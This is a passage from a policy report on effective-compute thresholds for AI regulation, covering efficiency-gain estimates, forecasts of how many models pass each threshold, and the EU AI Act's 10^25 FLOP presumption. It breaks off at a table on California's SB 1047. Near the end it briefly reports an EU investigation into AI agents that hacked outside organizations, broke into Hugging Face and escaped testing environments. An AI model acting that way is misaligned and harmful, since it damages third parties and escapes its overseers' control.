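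The 25% was a hypothetical change. Their curves fit the data closely, with margins of at most 0.001 on the exponents. But a close fit to small models is weak evidence that the curve keeps its shape at a million times the compute. They also expect tuning and data to cause more error than the fitting does. A newer baseline with an exponent closer to that of current models would probably reduce the problem, because the two curves would diverge more slowly.

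The developer may also run out of data for the baseline. Patel and Han's 2019 dataset has about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, that is enough for a model with 450 million parameters, which takes about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP to train. To scale the baseline further, the developer would have to repeat text, change the ratio or add new data, and each choice produces a different baseline.

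The multiplier is undefined if the baseline's performance levels off below the new model's, because no amount of compute would let the baseline catch up. This could easily happen with hard tasks and an old baseline, so the measure may work worst for the models with the most new abilities.

### Post-training and inference compute

A baseline curve usually describes pre-training, but much of a current model's ability comes from later stages. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI built by training GPT-4o to reason. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. Epoch AI thinks spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

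Effective compute could reflect this jump where a raw total would not. But o1-high also uses more computation on each answer, and part of its gain comes from that. The same trained model's effective compute would depend on whether the tester allowed short or long answers, and on whether the model had access to tools. Davidson and colleagues report the extra computation per answer alongside each gain, but this doesn't determine which setting a law should use.

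A baseline curve for reinforcement learning is also hard to build. Forethought finds no research that gives a clean relation between compute and gains from this training. Reinforcement learning seems to work badly on small models, which rarely succeed at a task and so have few successes to learn from. Small baseline runs may therefore be a poor guide to large ones. Anthropic lacked a metric for post-training gains and used elapsed time instead.

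Distillation creates a different difficulty because learning from a bigger model can give a student model a very large multiplier, even if its developer has found no better way to train from scratch. Epoch AI notes that a developer whose largest run is 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to reach the same capability with less compute, but not to reach a higher capability with 10^25 FLOP. The student's effective compute is still a fair description of its performance, but it would be a mistake to apply the student's multiplier to the company's next large model.

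### What a statute would have to fix

A legislature that set a threshold of "10^26 FLOP of effective compute" would also have to settle at least the following choices to define that quantity, either in the statute or in rules that the statute requires a regulator to write.

| What the law must specify | Example of a definite answer |
|---|---|
| Baseline method | Named public code for one architecture, frozen at a stated date |
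| Baseline data | A named dataset and tokenizer, with a limit on repeating text |
| Scaling rule | 20 tokens per parameter, with the learning rate tuned at each size |
| Baseline curve | One formula and set of constants, published by the regulator |
| Test | A frozen version of a task set, with stated weights |
| State of the new model | After all post-training, with stated tools and a limit on computation per answer |
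| Performance the baseline cannot reach | The model counts as above the threshold |
| Uncertainty | The central estimate decides, if the range is narrower than a stated factor |

The published curve is probably the most valuable item, because if each company fitted its own, two companies with identical models could get different answers without either making a mistake. The uncertainty rule would need to allow a much wider margin than the 30% the European Commission allows for raw compute, because the choice of Llama family alone can change a multiplier from 4.5 to 12.

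Once a regulator had fixed everything in the table, companies would no longer need to calculate a multiplier, because the threshold would amount to a minimum score on a given test. The corresponding FLOP figure would still be useful when a test became too easy to distinguish between models. If the regulator had kept its baseline models, it could run them on a harder test, fit a new curve and find the score that corresponds to the same 10^26 FLOP. However, a model's multiplier could differ between the two tests.

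## How efficiency gains change what a fixed threshold covers

Developers can build a better model with 10^26 FLOP each year, but a legal threshold set at that number stays the same until someone amends it. The faster training methods improve, the sooner the threshold goes out of date. Researchers' estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold.

### Measuring the yearly gain

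The usual figure is about three times a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all measured by how well they predicted standard collections of text. They then fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token becomes worth more over time:

N_eff = N × e^(p × t)

D_eff = D × e^(q × t)

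For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the loss depends on N_eff = N × e^(pt) and D_eff = D × e^(qt) instead of N and D, where t is the time in years since a reference date and p and q are rates of improvement. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(p + q) each year even if raw compute stays the same.

The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This means efficiency grew 2.7-fold per year, with a range of about 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on a 2024 estimate of a two- to sixfold gain per year.

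The newer models in the data were usually both larger and better designed, so it is hard to tell how much each change improved them. The fit also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimate far too high or too low, and Epoch AI calls the objection potentially devastating. With updated data, the confidence interval widens to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

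Over nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months compounds to a gain of about 7,400-fold. Ho and colleagues' rough extrapolation for 2014 to 2023 is higher, at about 22,000-fold, but they caution that no gain in their data reached 10,000-fold. Their study also covered only pre-training.

Ho and colleagues' 2025 benchmark scale gives a faster rate. At a given amount of compute, the capability scores of frontier models rose by about 0.297 a year, and k, the rate at which capability rises with compute, averaged 0.168. Efficiency gains therefore multiply effective compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. The three Llama families give separate estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models to isolate the effect of a model's own training compute. A legislator concerned with capability would want to include them, since a distilled model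 can do as much harm as any other model with the same capability. For that purpose, 6 may be too low.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. It tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each of several capability levels, then averages the trends using subjective weights. This is close to what a legislator wants to know, but the trends often depend on only a few models, and the result depends heavily on the weights. According to Epoch AI's survey of the research, the median of the same trends is only 16× per year, and the author, Aaron Scher, gives a best guess of 20×, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

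It is hard to believe that training efficiency could keep improving 60-fold a year for long. After three years, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 4.6 × 10^20, which a single A100 chip could perform in under three weeks at its rated speed.

Controlled experiments give much lower figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han measured an efficiency gain of 1.57 times a year from 2019 to 2025 when they changed the model recipe and the dataset together. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their small transformers to a gain of 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. They attribute 88% of that gain, in logarithmic terms, to two changes that help more at larger scales. Both teams could test only some of the published methods, and neither tested post-training, so their figures probably understate what a leading developer achieves.

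Several other estimates are also three or four times a year, but they don't all confirm the first one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running open models, not training efficiency, and reports that it falls by a factor of about three a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about four times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that these similar figures measure different things.

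Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was that efficiency across all training, including post-training, improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Epoch describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". A threefold yearly gain is a reasonable and perhaps cautious figure for worked examples, but a legislator couldn't safely write it into a formula.

### How much comes from data and post-training

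An efficiency gain of 10 times a year seems too large to come from better model designs alone. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later and has a fairly similar design. At 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's.

Better data probably explains much of the difference. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers have gained most by replacing loosely filtered web text with heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Patel and Han's experiments support this, since the multiplier from better data was about three times the one from better model recipes. But they warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without much harm. A large model trained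 only on a small, carefully filtered collection also has to repeat it many times, which can be worse than using more text of lower quality.

The source of an efficiency gain affects who benefits from it. Any developer can download a better public dataset, so the compute needed to reach a given ability falls for everyone. But leading companies spend billions of dollars on data they keep private, and smaller rivals can't use that data to reach the same ability with compute below a threshold. If developers choose data that resembles the benchmarks, the measured gain will overstate progress on other tasks. Epoch AI suspects that this happens but doesn't think it matters much, because models apply some of what they learn to new tasks.

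Post-training is harder to measure because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. Epoch AI's survey includes an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, amounted to roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on hard science and math benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this as an improvement as big as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. The gain arrived within a few months, so an average yearly rate is a poor guide to how much efficiency gains might weaken a threshold in any one year.

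### What happens to a threshold of 10^26

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, an ability that takes C FLOP today will take C / g^t FLOP after t years, so the result depends heavily on g. If g is 3, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, in three years.

| Gain per year | Where the rate comes from | FLOP needed after three years | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
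|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Small training experiments, 2019–2025 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 5.1 |
| 2.1 | Experiments extrapolated to larger models, 2012–2023 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 |
| 3 | Rounded historical estimate | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 |
| 6 | Combined benchmark scale | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 |
| 10 | Best guess for all training | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 |

Even at the slowest rate of efficiency gains, a developer could match the ability after three years with about a quarter of the compute, so California's threshold would no longer cover a new model with that ability. If efficiency tripled each year, the EU's lower threshold would also stop covering such a model after a little over two years.

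The cost falls as well. At Clark's 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $104 million, so 3.7 × 10^24 would cost about $4 million. If the computation a dollar buys also doubles every two years, the cost after three years would be about $1.4 million. Many more organizations can afford that, including some that have never dealt with a regulator.

### How many models pass the numbers

Developers have kept spending more on their largest models even as training methods have improved. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. The largest run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The number of models above any fixed threshold therefore rises, even as the threshold misses more models that perform as well as earlier frontier models.

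Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Another 22 models may exceed 10^25. The list ends in mid-2025 and doesn't count new versions built on the same training run, so the number of models on the market above each threshold is higher now.

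These counts are uncertain because many companies don't disclose their training compute. Epoch AI often estimates it from a model's benchmark scores instead, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Newer training methods can also make the estimates too high, which is partly why Epoch AI gave no figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro.

Two forecasts from spring 2025 give a rough idea of how many models now exceed 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicted 24 by the end of 2026, with a 90% range of 12 to 38. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its less and more aggressive scenarios.

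*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median projection of 165 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028, and its yearly growth rates imply about 77 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI expects 235 models above the higher 10^26 threshold by 2030, although its scenarios range from 61 to 528. A regulator that could examine every model above 10^26 in 2025 would need either many times the staff or a higher threshold to keep doing so in 2030.

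### Two aims that need opposite adjustments

Some legislators want to cover every model that can do a particular dangerous task, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack. They need a capability-tracking threshold, which has to fall in raw FLOP as methods improve. Others want to watch the most advanced models, where new abilities tend to appear first. They need a frontier-tracking threshold, which has to rise as developers train with more compute.

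Suppose that when a law passes, 10^26 FLOP is exactly the right threshold both for tracking a fixed level of capability and for tracking the frontier. If efficiency improves threefold a year and frontier compute grows fivefold, the right threshold three years later would be 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for capability and 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP for the frontier, which is almost 3,400 times higher. A threshold still at 10^26 FLOP would be too high for the first aim and too low for the second.

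A fixed threshold in effective compute serves the first aim. If the law sets it at 10^26 effective FLOP with a 2023 baseline, a new model in 2026 crosses it at about 3.7 × 10^24 raw FLOP, without an amendment to the law.

But the same threshold covers more and more models. The forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* implies about 32 new models above 10^25 raw FLOP during 2026, about 17 of them above 10^26. The effective-compute threshold would cover all 32, along with new models between 3.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the effective-compute threshold would fall to 10^23 raw FLOP by 2026. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed that level by May 2025, although an effective-compute threshold would leave out many of the older ones.

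A law could instead cover models trained with more than a set fraction of the compute used in the largest training run. Epoch AI's median projection is that only 11 notable models released in 2030 will exceed a tenth of the largest run's compute. The number stays manageable because the threshold rises as the largest run grows. But the law would also stop covering new models that only match earlier frontier models, even if those earlier models were dangerous.

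Erben and colleagues prefer to target the frontier, and would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A regulator has limited staff, and defenses can improve once an ability is widely known. For example, software companies might use the same AI models to find and fix the flaws that attackers would exploit. If defenses do improve, even a threshold that tracks capability should rise over time.

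The case for tracking capability is strongest where defenses improve slowly and the danger grows with the number of people who have the capability. By testing the first model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a government learns that the danger exists, but this doesn't make the twentieth such model safer, and that model's developer may have needed only a few percent of the compute used for the first. Whether a legislator should use effective compute as the trigger therefore depends partly on the harm in question and on how much good the first few tests do.

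### Reasoning training and longer answers

Epoch AI and its coauthors at Google DeepMind think that revising the threshold from time to time probably won't be enough, because developers now improve models in ways that add little or nothing to training compute. A legislature could rely on such revisions if efficiency gains came only from better pre-training.

OpenAI's step from GPT-4o to o1-high is the standard early example. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard math problems. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so if the extra training for o1-high added less than 10%, its total stayed below 4.2 × 10^25. Both models fall between the EU and California thresholds. If reasoning was worth a tenfold efficiency gain, o1-high's effective compute, measured against ordinary training of GPT-4o's kind, was around 3.8 × 10^26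 FLOP, well over California's 10^26.

A clearer case is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It scored 10% on a 2024 math competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. This training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the model it started from.

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a commercial analysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the company's gains came from post-training alone. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the frontier.

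This is a problem for both aims. A raw threshold just below GPT-4.5's training compute could have covered that model and missed its more capable successor, so even a regulator that only wants to watch the frontier can't assume that the largest training run produces the best model. The reversal may have been temporary, since Epoch AI predicted in the same article that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

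Ranking frontier models by performance is also difficult, because the leader depends on the test. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest overall capability score, 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. But Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164.

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses for each answer. Reasoning models tend to gain about the same number of points each time their reasoning grows longer by a fixed factor, so steady improvement requires exponentially more computation. Better tools can also raise performance. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3, with the same training compute, did much better with tools than without.

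Long answers cost money on every attempt, which limits misuse for a while, but the cost falls quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of these rates, a task that is a hundred times too expensive today becomes affordable in a little over two years, without a new training run that would trigger the law.

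### Hooker's critique and the case for keeping the threshold

Sara Hooker based her 2024 critique of compute thresholds on this weakening link between compute and ability. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. A fixed threshold would therefore miss capable small models while covering large ones that pose little risk. She recommended thresholds that adjust over time, combined with other measures of risk.

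Later evidence supports her point about small models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute. Compute also predicts average performance across many tasks much better than it predicts performance on any one task, and a dangerous ability may involve only one.

In their 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, and that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. They still consider compute the best measure available before a model's release.

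They defend the threshold only as a way to identify the frontier, and they want it reviewed twice a year. The EU AI Act also lets the Commission designate a dangerous model that falls below it. They point out that developers tend to reinvest efficiency gains in larger models, so the companies at the frontier still use the most compute. On this view, a small model that beats an old large one doesn't show that the threshold has failed, because neither model is at the frontier.

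This is a good answer if the law's purpose is to watch the leading developers, and it conflicts with Hooker's view less than it first appears to, since both sides want a threshold that moves. GPT-5 is a harder case for this answer than any small model, because the frontier itself advanced with less training compute. If the purpose is to cover every model with a given dangerous ability, Hooker's objection still applies. Reviewing a raw threshold twice a year would help only if the regulator kept lowering it, and each reduction would cover more models that lack that ability.

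## The EU AI Act's FLOP presumption and the ways to correct it

The EU AI Act counts raw training FLOP without adjusting for efficiency. It treats a high count as evidence that a model is among the most capable, but lets companies and the European Commission correct the result in several ways when the count is misleading. If these corrections work, a raw count could achieve much of what effective compute would.

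### A capability test with a number attached

The underlying legal test concerns capability. Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A company that provides a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

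The definition compares each model with the best ones, so the standard rises as those models improve and isn't tied to a fixed level of danger. It also leaves open whether an older model has to match today's best models or only those on the market when it came out.

Article 51(2) of the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. Recital 111, which explains the article, describes training compute as one relevant approximation of capability, given the state of the art when the Act took effect.

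A model can have high-impact capabilities under Article 51(1)(a) even if its training compute is below the presumption's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP qualifies, for example, if it performs as well as the best models. But the Act sets no benchmark score that the developer could use to check this, and a developer below the threshold has little reason to volunteer that its model qualifies.

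### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

*Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test, or after it becomes known that the model will. If the test is a FLOP count, the provider can know this before training. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. Because such an early notice contains little information about risk, they suggest further notices once training is complete and once the model is final.

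The provider can attach arguments to its notification that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to prove this, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack sufficient support. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also cover this process, and the Paul, Weiss law firm memo *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* treats notifying and contesting as the main subjects of the guidelines' systemic-risk section.

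This route can correct for inefficient training. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP and outdated methods to train a mediocre model. A trigger based on effective compute might never cover that model, but under the Act the company has to notify the Commission and then argue against the presumption.

The word "exceptionally" fits badly with the number of models involved. The forecast described earlier implies about 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. If only the 20 best count as the most advanced, the presumption is wrong about the other 57, at least when the Commission compares them with today's frontier, and most providers would qualify for what the Act calls an exception.

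The timing is also awkward, because a provider makes its case when it notifies, and a new model is likely to be closest to the frontier then. Article 52(5) lets a provider ask for a reassessment later, but only if the Commission designated its model individually. The provider must have new reasons and wait at least six months after the decision. The article gives no such right to a provider whose model qualified through the presumption. If that model is obsolete two years later, the obvious remedy is for the Commission to raise the threshold.

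### Designating models below the number

The FLOP presumption can also miss models that fall below its threshold. Article 51(1)(b) therefore lets the Commission designate such a model as one with systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts that advises it. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including the model's parameters, training data and compute, its input and output types, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many businesses and individuals use it.

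These criteria cover more than effective compute does. A model with modest abilities but a very large number of users could qualify for its impact alone. The references to tools and autonomy also let the Commission consider improvements that add little to training compute, such as those that made OpenAI's o1 much better than GPT-4o.

It is hard to decide what the model has to be equivalent to. Article 51(1)(b) refers back to high-impact capabilities, and so to the most advanced models. Recital 111 refers to capabilities or an impact "equivalent to those captured by the set threshold", which could be a much lower standard.

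Suppose a 2026 model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs as well as a typical 2023 model trained with 2 × 10^25. The Commission could designate the 2026 model under the recital's wording, because it matches a model above the threshold. Under the article's wording, it is years behind the frontier, so the Commission would probably have to rely on its impact instead. A recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it, so a designation based only on the recital would be risky to defend in court. An effective-compute threshold of 10^25 with a 2023 baseline would cover the model without either argument.

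The Commission also has to notice a model before it can designate it. *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, a 2025 article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, called it highly likely that the Commission would consider designating a mainstream model like DeepSeek's, whether or not it passed 10^25 FLOP. That seems right for a model that received so much news coverage. A little-known model with the same abilities could be on the market for a long time before the Commission built a case for designating it.

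### Changing the number

The Act addresses efficiency gains most directly in Article 51(3). According to Holistic AI's *Article 51*, a compliance company's copy of the text, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that may require this, and *Recital 111* repeats both. The legislators therefore knew that the same FLOP count would yield more capability over time, but they left efficiency out of the metric and relied on the Commission to revise the number.

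The Commission does this through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the legislators gave it. The European Parliament and the member states can block a delegated act but do not have to approve it, so this is much quicker than amending the law.

A revised raw threshold can imitate effective compute up to a point. If T is the threshold, C a model's raw training compute and K its efficiency multiplier, an effective-compute law covers the model when

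C × K > T

A regulator that lowers a raw threshold to keep up with efficiency covers it when

C > T / K_typical

where K_typical is the multiplier of an ordinary developer's methods. The two rules agree about any model with typical efficiency. If efficiency has tripled each year since the Act took effect in August 2024, K_typical was 9 by August 2026, and the Commission would have had to lower 10^25 to about 1.1 × 10^24. The table applies these figures to three hypothetical models released at that time.

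| Model | Raw FLOP | Multiplier | Effective FLOP | Above 10^25 raw? | Above 1.1 × 10^24 raw? | Above 10^25 effective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical methods | 2 × 10^24 | 9 | 1.8 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Distilled from a stronger model | 5 × 10^23 | 40 | 2 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| Outdated methods | 3 × 10^24 | 2 | 6 × 10^24 | No | Yes | No |

Revising the threshold fixes the first case but misclassifies the distilled model and the outdated one. In principle, the Commission could then designate the distilled model, and the outdated model's provider could rebut the presumption. Together, the three routes could classify models the same way as effective compute would, although designating the distilled model would depend on the more generous reading in Recital 111.

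The threshold doesn't need to be revised very often. With a threefold yearly gain, a threshold revised every six months would drift by a factor of about 1.7 between revisions. With a tenfold gain, the drift would be about 3.2. Errors of that size are no worse than those in estimates of effective compute.

The Commission would still need an estimate of K_typical, and published estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. Erben and colleagues ask whether the enforcement authorities could budget for ablation studies, in which researchers remove one improvement at a time and measure how much worse the model gets. They call these experiments prohibitively expensive. But a public body would need to run them only once for the whole industry, whereas effective compute would require a measurement for every model near the threshold.

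### Why outside experts advised raising it

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues advised raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They wanted it to cover only the top 10 to 20 models, and argued that 10^25 would cover too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The study gives their own views and does not bind the Commission.

An efficiency adjustment would lower the threshold instead of raising it, because it would track a fixed level of capability rather than the frontier. If efficiency triples each year, the adjusted threshold for August 2026 is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about 90 times lower than the one they recommended.

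Erben and colleagues list efficiency gains as a reason to lower the threshold and leave policymakers to choose between the two aims. The definition in Article 3(64) favors tracking the frontier, which supports their advice.

Their threshold of 10^26 FLOP fits their target of 10 to 20 models less neatly. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's public list had only two models with estimates above 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would have covered far fewer models than they intended, unless several companies had undisclosed models above it. The forecast of 24 such models by the end of 2026 is much closer to the target. Their call for a review twice a year deserves to be taken as seriously as the number itself, because by the time the Commission could have adopted and implemented 10^26, it might already have needed raising again.

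A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would also leave more models for the Commission to designate individually. It would exclude a model like o1-high, for example. Erben and colleagues accept such gaps because the Commission can designate these models, and they write that the threshold "does not need to be perfect". Their advice therefore depends on whether the Commission is willing and able to use that power.

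Other outside experts worked on how it might do so. In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre released six studies, including one on identifying high-impact capabilities and another on a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk.

### The dispute over updating the threshold

The Commission has known about both kinds of error since at least early 2025. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Pinsent Masons that many models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. The first point favors raising the threshold and the second favors lowering it. Pinsent Masons thought an increase would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, at a time when the US government was attacking EU technology rules.

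France and Germany also wanted an increase, to reduce the burden on their own companies, Luca Bertuzzi of the regulatory news service MLex reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). He added that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Since Article 52(2) already allows a rebuttal, they presumably wanted one that providers could use more easily. Combining the two changes makes sense if the purpose is to focus on frontier models, because an easier rebuttal would exempt harmless models that were still above the new threshold.

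Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, also wanted regular revision. Its *AI Act Simplification* (2025) proposed reviewing the systemic-risk threshold every six months. Over the longer term, if better tests became available, Bitkom wanted the Commission to supplement or replace the FLOP count with direct tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It pointed out that the Commission would have to update these benchmarks as well once models started getting nearly everything right.

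By October 2025, the German government had sent Brussels a paper proposing criteria that go beyond pure computing power, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. Unlike a higher threshold, new criteria could exclude some models above 10^25 FLOP and also include some below it.

The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider package of digital reforms. The legislators then passed the AI part of that package without changing the threshold. They adopted the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on May 29, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. Article 51 still has its original wording, according to Holistic AI,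 and the European Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to Article 52.

A delegated act remained possible, but the signals were mixed. In February 2026, an internal Commission document set priorities for the year's secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among them. It and Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) both report that the criteria for designating models were among the items given lower priority. It was unclear whether that ruled out adopting the criteria in 2026.

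This order of priorities is hard to reconcile with the experts' advice. A higher threshold would miss more of the capable models, so clear criteria for designating them would matter more.

A review also does not guarantee a new threshold. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold. Article 51(3) requires amendments "when necessary" but sets no deadline, so the Commission has wide discretion over when to act.

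There is a case for caution, because frequent changes to the threshold make it harder for companies to plan. Lowering the threshold is also more disruptive than raising it, which releases some providers from duties. A lower threshold could suddenly impose duties on models already on the market or halfway through training. Lowering it to account for efficiency gains would therefore be harder to carry out than the increase France and Germany want, even if the Commission thought both were justified.

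### What has happened since August 2026

In August 2026, the Commission gained powers to fine providers, demand documents, evaluate models and order corrective measures, according to the Chinese report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties, and that the office now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria. The 10^25 FLOP presumption therefore already affects what companies are accountable for.

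By early December 2026, there seemed to be no public report of a delegated act changing the threshold, a designation of a model below it, or a successful rebuttal. Some of this may have happened without being reported. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, but the list need not explain how each model qualified. If a provider rebutted the presumption, its model would not appear on the list.

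In the first major enforcement case under the Act, the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Lowering the FLOP threshold or switching to effective compute would not change that exclusion.

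According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. If one of the world's best-known developers can surprise the Commission, it may well overlook a capable model from an obscure one. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help.

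Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With about 77 models above the threshold, each person would have roughly two to evaluate before anyone looked for dangerous models below it.

### Whether the corrections can replace effective compute

If the aim is to monitor frontier models, the Act doesn't need to use effective compute as its trigger. The Commission could regularly raise the FLOP threshold and designate the occasional model that reaches the frontier with unusually little training compute. It has the legal power to do both, and there are few enough frontier developers that it could probably keep track of them. But it hasn't decided to act, and until it does, its staff will have to spread their attention over more models each year, many of them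 far from the frontier.

The Act is a much weaker substitute for an effective-compute trigger if the aim is to cover every model with a given dangerous ability. The Commission would have to keep lowering the threshold while two of the largest member states and its own outside experts want it raised. Designation could not easily cover the models below the threshold, because Article 51(1)(b) compares a model with the most advanced ones, and a model that uses less compute to match a two-year-old one will usually fall short. Effective compute would cover that model from the start if the law had fixed a baseline and a test.

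Article 51(3) allows the Commission to supplement benchmarks and indicators as well as amend the thresholds, so it could probably add effective compute as an indicator of high-impact capabilities without rewriting the Act, and keep the raw count for the presumption. Replacing the raw count altogether would go further than changing a number, and might need new legislation. As an indicator, effective compute could help the Commission decide which models below 10^25 FLOP to examine, and a provider above that threshold could cite a low estimate in a rebuttal. An error in the estimate would also do less damage than if effective compute were the trigger, because the Commission would weigh the estimate against other evidence before deciding.

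## Capability-equivalence clauses in California bills and the laws that followed

In 2024, California legislators tried to write a legal definition that would account for efficiency gains without requiring a regulator to designate models or revise the threshold. Early drafts of SB 1047, an AI safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and included a capability-equivalence clause, which also covered models below the threshold if they performed as well as models above it. Wiener dropped the clause in June 2024, almost four months before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. California's later law, SB 53, uses a FLOP threshold without such a clause.

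### The wording from February to May

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047. The bill's duties applied to developers of a "covered model", and the definition of that term changed several times.

| Version (2024) | FLOP test | Other models covered |
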